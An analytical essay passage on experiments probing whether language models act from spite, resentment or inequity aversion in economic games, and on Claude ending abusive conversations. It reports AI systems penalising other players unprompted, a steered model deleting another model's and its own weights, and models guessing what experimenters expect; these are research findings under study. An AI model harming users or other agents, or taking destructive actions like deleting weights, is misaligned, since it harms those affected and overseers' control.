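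A model that guesses what the experimenter expects can produce any pattern of choices, including the human one. It might reject the standard offer, accept the random split and decline to cause unprovoked harm because those are familiar results. Experimenters could make guessing harder by changing the story, for example to a dispute over computing time, and by using payoffs with no published results.

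### Which of the cases have researchers run?

The studies of language models as responders described here all used the first case. None changed the proposer's alternatives, let chance set the split, ran an impunity game or offered the exact unprovoked choice in the last row. Current results therefore can't distinguish between the main explanations, even for models that reject low offers.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) offers models a similar choice, but after provocation. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give away 50, which the game doubles for the recipient. The model is told that it gave 50 and its partner gave nothing, which leaves it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It can then pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. With the weights in the table, both the spiteful and the inequity-averse chooser would pay, and a resentful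 one might too, so a decision to punish wouldn't show which motive was responsible.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports the closest result to unprovoked harm. The models played a public goods game in which they could pay to penalise other players after seeing everyone's contributions to a common pool. Some models penalised the highest contributor in the first round. Retaliation doesn't explain the penalties, because those a model received in one round had almost no relation to those it imposed in the next.

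Spite doesn't explain the choice of target very well, though. If each penalty costs the same and does the same damage, linear spite gives the model no reason to prefer one target over another. A player who dislikes being behind should penalise low contributors, who keep more and so end up richer. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes the behaviour as a reflex aimed at the most conspicuous player. Misunderstanding what the penalty is for could also produce it.

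*The Pain Axis* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 (32B) choices between two buttons. Qwen never chose to delete another model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, when it could do nothing instead. Qwen apparently had nothing to lose by deleting them, so a chooser with any positive s would have done so if it regarded the deletion as a loss to the other model. But training against destructive actions would also explain Qwen's choices.

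The researchers then steered the model by adding an internal pattern associated with pain, and it chose to delete the other model's weights 58% of the time. This isn't good evidence of spite either. With the same steering, it chose to delete its own weights rather than do nothing 75% of the time, and even steering in a random direction made it delete the other model's weights 21% of the time. The steering seems to have made the model more destructive in general.

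Researchers could adapt money-burning games from experiments on people. In these games, participants can spend their own money to reduce someone else's earnings and get nothing in return. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a version in which people received 40 pence that they could spend on cutting another person's bonus. Many of the targets had used a language model for their work, so participants may have thought those targets didn't deserve the money. To test the last case in the table, the other player would need to have earned the same amount as the chooser without doing anything objectionable.

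### When a model leaves an abusive conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* that these models could end conversations with persistently harmful or abusive users. It developed the feature mainly as part of its research into the possible welfare of AI systems, though it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In earlier tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

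A model that ends a conversation is acting like a player who refuses an offer in the impunity game, because ending it does little to hurt the other person. According to Anthropic, the user can't send more messages in that conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message. Spite is a poor explanation for leaving, since a spiteful model could do more harm by staying and giving bad advice.

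Resentment fits better, since the model leaves after the user has behaved badly, but so does an aversion to the content, whoever is responsible for it. An experimenter could test which it is by having a polite user ask for a translation of a letter containing the same insults. Resentment would give the model no reason to leave, but an aversion to the words themselves would. Such an aversion can be weak. In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read more of the belittling letters when it earned coins for entering the room that held them.

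Claude may also leave abusive conversations because of Anthropic's instructions. The company tells Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks, and not to leave when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would leave abusive conversations even if it had no preference about them.

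The simulations are more informative than the released feature if the model could choose in them whether to stay or leave without such instructions. Even then, it may have learned in earlier training that people should walk away from abuse. An experimenter could let it choose between leaving, asking for an apology, continuing normally, or giving up something small to have the user locked out for a day. If it could leave without giving anything up, the goal of ending the abuse would not by itself explain a choice to lock the user out.
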